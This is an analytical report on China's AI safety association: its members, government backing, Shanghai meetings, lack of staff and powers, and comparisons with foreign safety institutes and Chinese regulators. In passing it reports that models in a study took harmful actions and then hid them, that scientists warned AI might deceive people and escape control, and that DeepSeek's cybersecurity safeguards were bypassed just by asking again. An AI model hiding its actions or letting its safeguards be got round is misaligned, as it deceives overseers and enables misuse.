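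**Fu Ying** contributes diplomatic experience. Her centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security, and in 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles that included keeping the technology safe and controllable. She is no longer an official, although Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* introduced her as "a representative of China" and the network as "official". The Chinese government's representative at the summit was Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing.

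**Zeng Yi**, a professor at the Institute of Automation, was a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI. He has also briefed the Security Council, warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He contributed to the International AI Safety Report and sits on a national committee that helps shape Chinese policy on AI governance.

**Zhou Bowen** is the director and chief scientist of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In 2024, he proposed the "45-degree law", which holds that AI safety should advance in proportion to AI capability. The name refers to the diagonal line that progress would follow on a graph of safety against capability. A year later, an official from China's economic planning agency praised the idea as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety.

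**Wei Kai** heads the AI institute at CAICT, the association member that works most closely with developers. He is not Wei Liang, the CAICT vice president who spoke in Paris. **Xu Wei**, Yao's deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, does technical research on AI risk. He co-wrote a March 2025 paper on how AI agents behave in simulated high-stakes situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models tested took harmful actions without malicious instructions and then tried to hide them.

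These people give the association access to party leaders, the cabinet, the United Nations and foreign scientists. Most of them had that access before the association existed, so it is hard to tell how much the association has added. Singer and colleagues expected its effect to come more from the greater influence of its member institutions and experts than from the association itself.

### Tsinghua as the hub

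Tsinghua is the closest thing the association has to a headquarters. In February 2025, DigiChina found the university listed as the main contact. AI Frontiers reported in October that the association's official address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue, Fu and Xu all work there. Three of the four co-hosts of the July 2026 workshop were Tsinghua institutes.

Singer and colleagues call Tsinghua University the association's "intellectual and organizational nucleus". They explain this partly by the political role of Chinese professors, who often bring policy ideas and foreign experience to senior leaders. Chinese universities are also close to the party, and party officials usually serve as their presidents. Tsinghua trains much of China's technical elite and has had international connections since its founding, which owed much to American educational influence.

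A foreign safety institute that contacts the association will therefore reach a university before a ministry. That makes an informal conversation easier to arrange, especially for a government wary of official talks with China, but whoever answers may have to ask someone else before agreeing to anything.

Tsinghua institutes published the main accounts of the Paris launch and the July 2026 workshop, and they may have given the university's own people more space than another member would have. The association's address and telephone number are better evidence of Tsinghua's central role, because they do not depend on how Tsinghua reports events.

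### Staff, money and legal form

The few public observations of the association's organisation are spread over a year and a half.

| Date | Source | Staff and budget | Director and secretariat | Legal or government status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DigiChina | No information | No director announced; unclear whether it would have a secretariat | No clear sign that it is a formal government office |
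| June 2025 | Singer and colleagues | No apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own | No formal secretariat; Tsinghua figures could help to form one | Exact relationship with the government unclear |
| October 2025 | AI Frontiers | No dedicated staff or budget of its own | Leaders shown on the website | Relationship with the government still ambiguous |
| July 2026 | Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University | No information | No information | "Collaborative network" |

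The same three researchers made the June and October 2025 observations, so the two are not independent. There is no public evidence that the situation had changed by July 2026, but no equally detailed outside study has appeared since October 2025. A small secretariat could have started work since then without attracting attention.

The British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, whereas the Chinese association depends on people paid by its members. They can organise a conference session or a workshop, as they have done in Shanghai. Sustained work would be harder, because laboratory researchers have their own projects and the association has no known funds to pay for their time.

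Its legal form is also unclear. A national association in China would ordinarily register with the civil affairs ministry and have an official body to supervise it, while a "network" could be just an agreement among its members. The July 2026 description of the association as a "collaborative network" and a "platform for dialogue" fits such an agreement but does not rule out registration. A registered body could normally sign contracts and hold money in its own name, whereas an informal network would need Tsinghua or another member to do so for it.

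### What does government support mean?

The association's supporters claimed official backing from the start. Fu used the phrase "with government support" in Paris, and Tsinghua's account of the launch used similar wording, but at first no official publicly confirmed this backing.

Huo Fupeng spoke at the association's session at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. According to Concordia AI, he said that several institutions had established the association "with the support of the government", and this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, opened the session.

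Huo's statement shows that the founders had not invented or exaggerated their claim of support. It also gives some weight to a guess that Singer and colleagues made a month earlier. They thought the NDRC might be the department behind the association, because it had recently taken a larger role in AI governance. But Huo only heads a centre at the commission, and he spoke of support from "the government" without naming a department, so he could have been describing a decision made outside the commission.

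The other evidence suggests several possible government backers. CAICT and CCID belong to the industry ministry. A vice minister of science and technology led the Chinese delegation at Bletchley, and Fu's background is in the foreign ministry. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates public generative AI services, has no visible role in the association. Any of these bodies might have approved the project, and it may have needed approval from more than one.

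"Support" could mean permission to use China's name abroad, help arranging events, regular funding or a formal assignment. Huo's words imply at least permission, and even that matters in China, because state institutions could hardly have presented themselves as the country's counterpart to foreign government institutes without it. But neither Huo nor Fu named a supervising ministry, a budget or a document setting out the association's duties, and as of July 2026 there was no public evidence of any of these.

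The association nevertheless described itself that month as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Its experts can explain Chinese thinking and take foreign ideas back to officials they know. But the association has no published mandate, so a foreign government cannot tell whether an agreement with it would commit any Chinese ministry to act.

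## What has the association done as China's representative abroad?

The association has mostly represented China to foreigners who came to Shanghai. Its two best-documented events since Paris both took place there during the World AI Conference (WAIC), in July 2025 and July 2026. WAIC is an annual event strongly backed by the central government. This record may be incomplete, especially for side events at foreign summits such as the one India hosted in February 2026.

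### A public session in July 2025

On 26 July 2025, the first day of that year's WAIC, the five-month-old association ran a three-hour plenary session on development and safety. Concordia AI called it the association's first major publicised activity since its launch, and the first of WAIC's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The three main forums of 2024 had covered global governance, industrial development and science. Concordia counted the plenary among the three most authoritative of the 2025 conference's more than 100 sessions.

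Prominent foreign speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the American computer scientist David Patterson. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the heads of both member bodies under the industry ministry. Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, said that countries had to meet the challenge of AI safety together. Huo Fupeng, the planning agency official who confirmed the association's government backing at the session, called for joint work on frontier safety research, standards and policy.

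In the most notable speech, Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) fields. British and American researchers were already testing models for such risks, but according to AI Frontiers, China had previously given these risks limited attention. CAICT tests models, helps to write standards and advises the government, so Yu is better placed than most academics to turn a warning into a test. However, the warning was one passage in a speech, and Concordia's account does not mention him proposing any test or rule to address the risks.

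The association also hosted panels at the conference, including one on "The Global Governance of AI Development and Safety". Speakers discussed systemic risks from AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and technical verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping their promises about AI. AI Frontiers said the panels were well attended and that many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time, but conceded that the events were "only words".

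The plenary's most concrete result was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, in which foreign institutes had no reported part. The event gave foreign experts a large Chinese audience and the association some standing in China, but it produced no known agreement between the association and the foreign experts.

### A closed-door meeting in July 2026

The workshop of 18 July 2026 was smaller and more technical. The association held it behind closed doors in the evening at a convention centre on Shanghai's West Bund, under the title "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure: Evaluation, Standards and Cooperation". The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, one of the co-hosts, published the main account four days later. Apart from the workshop's title, that account contains nothing about critical infrastructure, such as power grids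 or hospitals.

Yao opened the meeting and said that safety could not be achieved in isolation. He called for open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. Xue then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and other researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their work.

Participants in the open discussion talked about evaluation methods, the role of AI safety research institutions and the mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's safety standards or test results. If Britain and China had such an arrangement, a company whose model had passed a test in Shanghai might not have to repeat it in London. The two countries would first have to agree on what the test measures, how to run it and which laboratories to trust.

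WAIC's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released a year earlier, had already called for shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. Concordia doubted how much effect the plan would have, partly because it named no government body to carry it out. The association was a natural place to work on the details, and the topics discussed in July 2026 suggest that its organisers thought so too. But the Tsinghua account describes only discussion and mentions no joint test, shared method or signed document.

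In the available account, the organisers did not claim that the meeting produced an agreement, but that doesn't show it achieved nothing. A closed meeting may lead to results that nobody announces. Officials can also speak more freely without an audience, which may be worth more to them than a public statement.

### Who deals with the association?

Guests at the 2026 workshop included members of the British, American, Dutch, Indian, Singaporean and South Korean delegations to the conference, as well as science and technology officials from foreign embassies in China. This is the best public evidence that foreign governments have some contact with the association. It is weaker evidence of contact with foreign safety institutes, because a national delegation to a trade and technology conference may consist of academics or business people, and the Tsinghua institute did not say which organisations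 had sent the delegates.

The embassy officials' attendance is easier to interpret because reporting on Chinese science and technology is part of their job. An evening with Yao, Xue and the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be useful to them whether or not their governments wanted to cooperate. Their presence shows interest in what the association's experts think, but it does not mean they recognize the association as an equal partner.

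The association's original aim was more ambitious. DigiChina wrote just before the Paris launch that China was positioning it "to take a seat at the table" after being left out of the international network of safety institutes. China was still not a member when the network changed its name in 2025. As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that the association has run a joint test or signed a formal agreement with the institutes of Britain, Singapore or any other country.

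Chinese researchers have still adopted some foreign technical methods. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, in its study of frontier risks. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, saw the laboratory's work as a sign that Chinese evaluations were moving closer to those in Britain and the United States. However, the British institute publishes Inspect for anyone to use, so the laboratory could run it without an agreement or even a conversation, and without a formal relationship between the Chinese and British institutes.

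### The American restrictions on one member

In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States placed BAAI, one of the association's eight founders, on its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. A listing prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with the listed body or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers notes that the usual justification is a link to foreign military activity.

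The listing does not prohibit all contact. Non-commercial interaction remains legal, so an American scientist can still sit on a panel with a BAAI researcher. The limits are less clear in technical work. Two laboratories comparing how they test a model for dangerous abilities may need to exchange software, unpublished results or detailed instructions, and a lawyer might see some of this as a transfer of technology. AI Frontiers expects the listing to have a chilling effect, with people avoiding even permitted contact because they are unsure of the rules or worried about how it will look.

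Because the association is a network, an American institute that wanted to run a joint test through it with Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to consider whether BAAI, as a fellow member, might receive the material. The institute could avoid the problem by dealing with one laboratory directly, but then it would hardly need the association. Losing BAAI from such exchanges is especially unfortunate because it helped host the Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on red lines a year before the listing.

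In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that how the association handled geopolitical tensions would help shape the debate about frontier risks in China and abroad. The listing was an early example of such a tension, and the association had no power to resolve it.

### Scientists and think tanks

China has several other channels for talking to foreigners about AI. Some involve the association's leading figures, and most have produced more in writing than the association has.

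| Channel | Who speaks for the Chinese side | Known result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The association | Experts from its member institutions | Meetings in Shanghai; no known agreement, joint test or shared method with a foreign body |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists and policy experts | Joint statements, including those of July 2025 and April 2026 |
| Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue | Scholars at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | An interim report, and three reports on AI terms from each side |
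| World AI Cooperation Organization | The Chinese government, through its foreign minister | A founding agreement signed by 29 countries |
| US–China government dialogue | A team under Vice Premier He Lifeng | Agreement to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest comparison. Yao, Bengio and two other scientists started them in October 2023, well before the association existed. The fourth took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and ended the day before the association's plenary. Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu Ying signed its "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. The statement called on developers to give safety assurances and on countries to commit to red lines that others could verify.

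Many of the same people were therefore in the same city in the same week, and they issued their joint warning in the dialogues' name rather than the association's. One likely reason is that a scientist can sign a statement as an individual, whereas a text in the association's name might need approval from eight state-supervised institutions and perhaps a ministry.

The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, produced another signed statement. The signatories warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They asked countries to work together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. Yao took part, but the organisers were the Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University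 research group, not the association.

The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue is older and deals more with military and diplomatic questions. It began in October 2019 between the Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu founded, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Diplomats call such talks "track two" because the participants are experts and former officials who cannot commit their governments. By June 2026, the two sides had held 14 dialogues, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. They had published an interim report, and each had issued three reports on the meaning of AI terms.

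Reports on terminology address a real obstacle, even if they sound like a small result after seven years. Chinese and American officials can easily use words such as "safety" or "loss of control" to mean different things. Other people can also use these reports, while nobody has reported a similarly usable result from the association's two meetings.

Fu has also remained active in her own right, and in February 2026 she called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of leaders and security officials. Her speeches do not necessarily represent the association. Foreign listeners may see her as a former vice minister, the founder of a Tsinghua centre or the association's best-known advocate.

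### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese government has given far more political support to another body, a global AI cooperation organisation that Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC in July 2025, on the same day as the association's plenary. At a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu then invited other countries to help design it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* noted that Xi Jinping and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal at international meetings later that year, but few details were public.

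On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Kenya's state broadcaster, KBC. The agreement says WAICO should make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The next day, President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

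*China Plants The Flag*, a newsletter article about the launch, counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the members, along with Brazil, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus, Serbia and others, but no major Western democracy. Kenya, which it lists as a signatory, was also a founding member of the network of safety institutes, so a country can evidently join both groups.

WAICO and the association overlap most on capacity-building, the last of the association's six proposals in Paris. Seventeen months later, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, China Economic Review reported. The association has no known budget, so it could not have made such a pledge.

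The association and WAICO are less aligned on the role of the United Nations. In Paris, the association had proposed the UN as the main forum for AI governance, while China Economic Review describes WAICO as part of an effort to shape governance outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative China announced in 2023. He seems to have regarded it as compatible with the UN's work, but his general support for giving every country a voice does not settle how WAICO and the UN would divide their tasks.

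There is no public evidence that the association has a formal role in WAICO. Its workshop took place in Shanghai two days after the signing, and the Tsinghua institute's account does not mention WAICO. The two may serve different audiences. WAICO gives China a forum with countries that mainly want access to AI. Britain and the United States have not joined WAICO, but the association can still invite experts from both countries to discuss the risks of the most advanced models.

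### The US–China government dialogue

The most important talks about those models now take place between governments. China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI risks in May 2024, and later that year agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* recounts. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed the agreement publicly on 19 May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

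Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had exchanged views on AI during trade negotiations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, treats this as the first round of the dialogue and names Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as its leaders. The two sides agreed to create a channel for communicating about major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

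Later that month the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese sources call it the China–US AI dialogue. UDN dated the next round 27 November, and on 24 November the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described that round as due. The dialogue had therefore met at least once by 24 November, in September.

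The two presidents also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is an American official's account, and he gave no details of how either side would check the other's conduct. The two governments were evidently willing to talk about risks while still competing, since that same week the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

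As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that the association or its leaders take part in the government dialogue. They have no obvious way to join, because economic officials lead both sides and, according to UDN, the teams prepared the second round within the framework of the trade talks. A Chinese negotiator who needed advice on testing could ask CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory directly.

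People close to the association may still have some influence on the agenda. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the centre that Fu founded at Tsinghua, called for technical exchanges on evaluating AI, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Four months later the governments agreed on an incident channel. In November, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the plan also included sharing test methods. But Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, had made similar suggestions in the same week as Xiao. The ideas were common among Chinese experts, and the Americans had their own reasons to want them, so the similarity is weak evidence that anyone at Tsinghua persuaded the negotiators.

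The association could find a more direct opening in the technical work that the dialogue now requires. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, lists questions that the two sides still have to answer together: how to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what happens if one side fails to do so. The association's members include several of the Chinese institutions best qualified to help with the definitions.

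Running the channel would require someone in China to answer at any hour, judge how serious a report was and alert the right ministries, for example if an American official called to say that a model had escaped its operators' control. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not identified who would staff the channel. The association is an unlikely choice because it had no dedicated staff when researchers last described its organisation, in October 2025.

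## Does the association have any power over Chinese AI developers?

As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that any Chinese law, regulation or official document gives the association power over AI companies. According to AI Frontiers, the Communist Party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system led many observers to expect a Chinese institute that would test frontier models domestically. AI Frontiers describes what has emerged so far as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

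Like the British and American institutes, the association can't order companies to do anything. But those institutes have cooperation from developers and people who can run tests.

### Five kinds of power

A public body might have any of five powers over a developer: to demand information, obtain a model before release, test it, publish a result that names it, or delay or stop the release.

The association's Paris initiative encourages companies to share information but does not require them to hand over, for example, their own test results or accident records. A company that ignores the initiative breaks no rule.

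Access to a model before release matters because the developer can still fix it or withhold it. The association would need a legal right to such access or the company's consent, and there is no public evidence that it has either. A member laboratory may have its own arrangement with a company, but that would not entitle the other seven members to see the model.

Testing a model often requires no permission from the developer, because anyone with enough computing power and skill can test a model whose weights are public. As of October 2025, however, the association lacked the staff to run such tests.

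Anyone who tests a public model can publish the result and name the model, but a company that shares an unreleased model with testers may ask for secrecy in return. There is no public evidence that the association has published a result that names the model tested. CAICT, a member with a regular testing programme, invites companies to register for its tests and leaves most results anonymous, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

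Delaying or stopping a release against the company's wishes requires legal force, which the association did not claim for itself in its Paris initiative.

### Comparison with three other institutes

UK AISI is the best resourced of the institutes with available figures. It reports £66 million in annual funding and more than 100 technical staff. It began without regulatory powers, and there is no public evidence that it has gained any since.

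Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 the center still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed a law to establish it.

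France's institute, INESIA, is a network like the association. Legal authority over the developers of general-purpose models lies with the European Union's AI Office.

| | The association | UK AISI | CAISI (United States) | INESIA (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No published mandate | Office in a government department | Office in the Commerce Department; no permanent legal standing (May 2026) | Network of existing organisations |
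| Staff | None of its own (October 2025) | More than 100 technical staff | No current figure found; no permanent director (November 2026) | No figure found |
| Annual budget | None of its own (October 2025) | £66 million | $10 million | No figure found |
| Access to models | No known agreement with a developer | Voluntary cooperation by developers | Agreements with five American developers | No information found |
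| Demand information | No known power | No known power | No known power | No known power |
| Obtain a model before release | No known power or agreement | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | No information found |
| Test a model | No tests of its own (June 2025) | Yes | Yes, more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | No information found |
| Publish a named result | None known | Yes, including Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Has stopped publishing its research (November 2026) | No information found |
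| Delay or stop a release | No known power | No known power | No known power | No known power |

### Agreements instead of orders

The American agreements show how much an institute can do without legal force. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements from 2024, which they renegotiated. Developers often give the institute versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers find out what a model can do, which its refusals might hide in the finished product.

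At the time, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review of models before release, but the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 kept the system voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

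The order gave a large part of the work to another agency, the National Security Agency. Its director helps set a classified standard for cyber capabilities and decides which models meet it. The government can then ask participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their release to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House had still not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

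CAISI's access to models has grown while the institute has become less stable. One director lasted four days, and the next resigned after about three months. The Associated Press reported that by November the institute had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. American developers still let the government see their models early, but the public learns little about what the testers find.

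The British institute publishes more. In April 2026 it released its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the institute depended on access that the company controlled. The evaluation named the model, so other governments, potential customers and rival developers knew which one it concerned. An anonymous result can show that a problem exists somewhere in the industry, but it puts little pressure on the company responsible.

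The institute has also published a finding that a user could get around the cybersecurity safeguards of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, just by asking again, as the newsletter AI Under Heaven reported in July 2026. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a foreign institute can examine its models without an agreement. The association could do the same from Beijing if it had people to run the tests.

Access and capacity therefore explain most of the gap between the association and these two institutes. Legal force explains less, though it may still matter indirectly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using two Anthropic models, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The restrictions were temporary, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) links them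 to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that CAISI made the decision, but a company that negotiates with CAISI knows what its parent department can do, whereas nobody has publicly identified a ministry above the association.

The association would not need a new law to sign similar agreements with Chinese companies. It would need testers, secure computers and confidentiality rules, which some of its members could probably supply. Giving the companies a reason to sign might be harder. CAISI offers American developers a single point of contact in government for testing. Chinese developers already answer to regulators with real powers, so an agreement with the association could add another test without removing any existing duty.

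### Who can give orders in China?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of public generative AI services. Its authority comes largely from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which it issued with six other government bodies in 2023. Under the measures, providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Officials can inspect a provider and require it to explain its training data and algorithms. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, they can order it to suspend the service.

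These are strong powers, and they cover several things the association can't do, but the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop a model without offering such a service. A chatbot for Chinese consumers is clearly covered, but it is less clear how far the measures apply when a company only posts a model's weights for others to download.

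The industry ministry, MIIT, was one of the six other bodies that issued the measures. It also runs a national database of software vulnerabilities, which it used in February 2026 to warn about certain versions of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China. Although two of the association's members belong to the ministry, the ministry has not publicly given the association any of its authority over companies.

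TC260, the national standards committee, influences companies through standards and guidance. Most Chinese national standards are recommended (coded "GB/T") rather than mandatory (coded "GB"). A recommended standard does not bind a company on its own, but it can become hard to avoid if a regulator uses it to judge whether the company has met a legal duty. TC260 also publishes a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to make new binding ones and kept its influence partly through updates to this framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

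The 2025 edition of the framework warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed response unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from these models. TC260 had issued a third edition by September 2026.

The association's leading figures come closest to making rules through the standards committee TC260. On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs, according to AI Safety in China. The other vice-chairs come from China's cybersecurity emergency response team, a police research institute and a government centre for security testing. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks and mutual recognition of evaluation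 results, which the association's workshop also discussed in July. Zhou and Wei can now help write standards that regulators may enforce, but they hold these positions through TC260, not through the association.

### What must frontier developers do?

Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, has said that little of this system deals specifically with frontier models. According to ChinAI's March 2026 summary of an interview with Zhang, Chinese regulation does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

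A Chinese company can therefore face strict rules on what its chatbot says about politics without having to check regularly whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Reporting also works only if somebody has looked for the danger, so a developer that never tests for biological misuse will have nothing to report about it.

The laws changed little on this point in 2026. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI found that the clause introduced no new legal requirements. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed AI laws, and the newest group, from Nanjing University, published its draft in April, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

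The proposal from scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes furthest on frontier risks. According to a summary, its planned fourth version would have developers monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophes that could follow from a loss of control. If a law included this, testing for extreme risks would no longer be voluntary. But these proposals are scholars' drafts, not government bills, and in spring 2026 AI Safety in China described it as unclear whether or when a comprehensive law would appear.

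### The export controls of autumn 2026

The largest change came from the commerce ministry, which joined the science ministry on 16 October 2026 in proposing export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence to transfer the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, source code and architecture.

A model would fall under the licence requirement if it met any one of three conditions:

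- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the total amount of computation;
- it had at least two trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training;
- it ranked among the world's top ten in certain capabilities or other public measures.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the threshold for parameters, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The third condition is much vaguer. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the measures it lists include safety performance so, read literally, it could require a company to get an export licence because its model was one of the ten safest in the world.

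A commerce ministry spokesperson said the export controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's analysts thought the section on frontier models was primarily meant to protect intellectual property. The conditions fit that reading better, because they depend on a model's size, computing power or rank rather than on whether it failed a safety test.

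The effect on open-weight models is uncertain. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers "automatic authorisation" for some open-source exports. It is less clear what a company must do before it publishes new weights. Colville says in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the key question is whether the rules will be little more than extra paperwork or give the government a new way to control open-source AI.

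*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin dated 20 November, describes the licences as still a proposal. A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies had applied since 16 October. Both measures give power to the commerce ministry, and there is no public evidence that the association has a role in either.

### A hypothetical case

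A hypothetical case shows how the different kinds of authority would work together. A Chinese company plans to publish the weights of a new model on a Friday. On the Monday before, a laboratory that belongs to the association finds that the model gives dangerous help with biology, enough to guide a person with little training past steps that would normally stop them.

The laboratory could have found the problem only if the company had given it the model. The laboratory and the company would probably have agreed on who could see the results. The association would not automatically have access to the model or the report, and the other members might not know the test had taken place.

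The laboratory would tell the company first. No known rule requires it to tell the association. Zhang says the government expects timely reporting, but the published summary does not specify which ministry should receive such a report or how serious the danger must be to warrant one. A TC260 guideline on AI emergencies sets out some procedures but refers only briefly to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI. In practice, the head of a state-backed laboratory would probably call an official he already knew. If the laboratory were Zhou's, he could reach cybersecurity and police experts through his TC260 working group.

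The company could stop the release most easily, by withholding the weights. A real developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. But in the invented case the company would lose attention and customers by delaying, and its managers might decide that the laboratory was being too cautious.

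If they refused to wait, the CAC could act against a chatbot that the company offered to the public in China. Its power to stop the company from posting the weights is less certain, because the 2023 measures deal with services. The commerce ministry might have authority if the model met one of the conditions in the draft export rules. Akin lists no condition about a model's ability to help with biological weapons, although the draft would ban exports of certain techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. A smaller model could pose the same biological danger while staying below every threshold.

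Formal powers may not decide the matter. A Chinese company that received a call from a senior official would be unlikely to release a model the next day, however the measures treat model weights. The government therefore has more power in practice than its written rules suggest, but somebody must get the warning to the right official before the release. The association's leaders have good contacts and could help with that. They could also bring experts together to check the result, but they could not order the company to wait.

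A British or American institute that made the same discovery could not order a delay either. But it would be a government office with direct access to ministers or senior officials, and it would often already have an agreement with the company about how to handle the finding.

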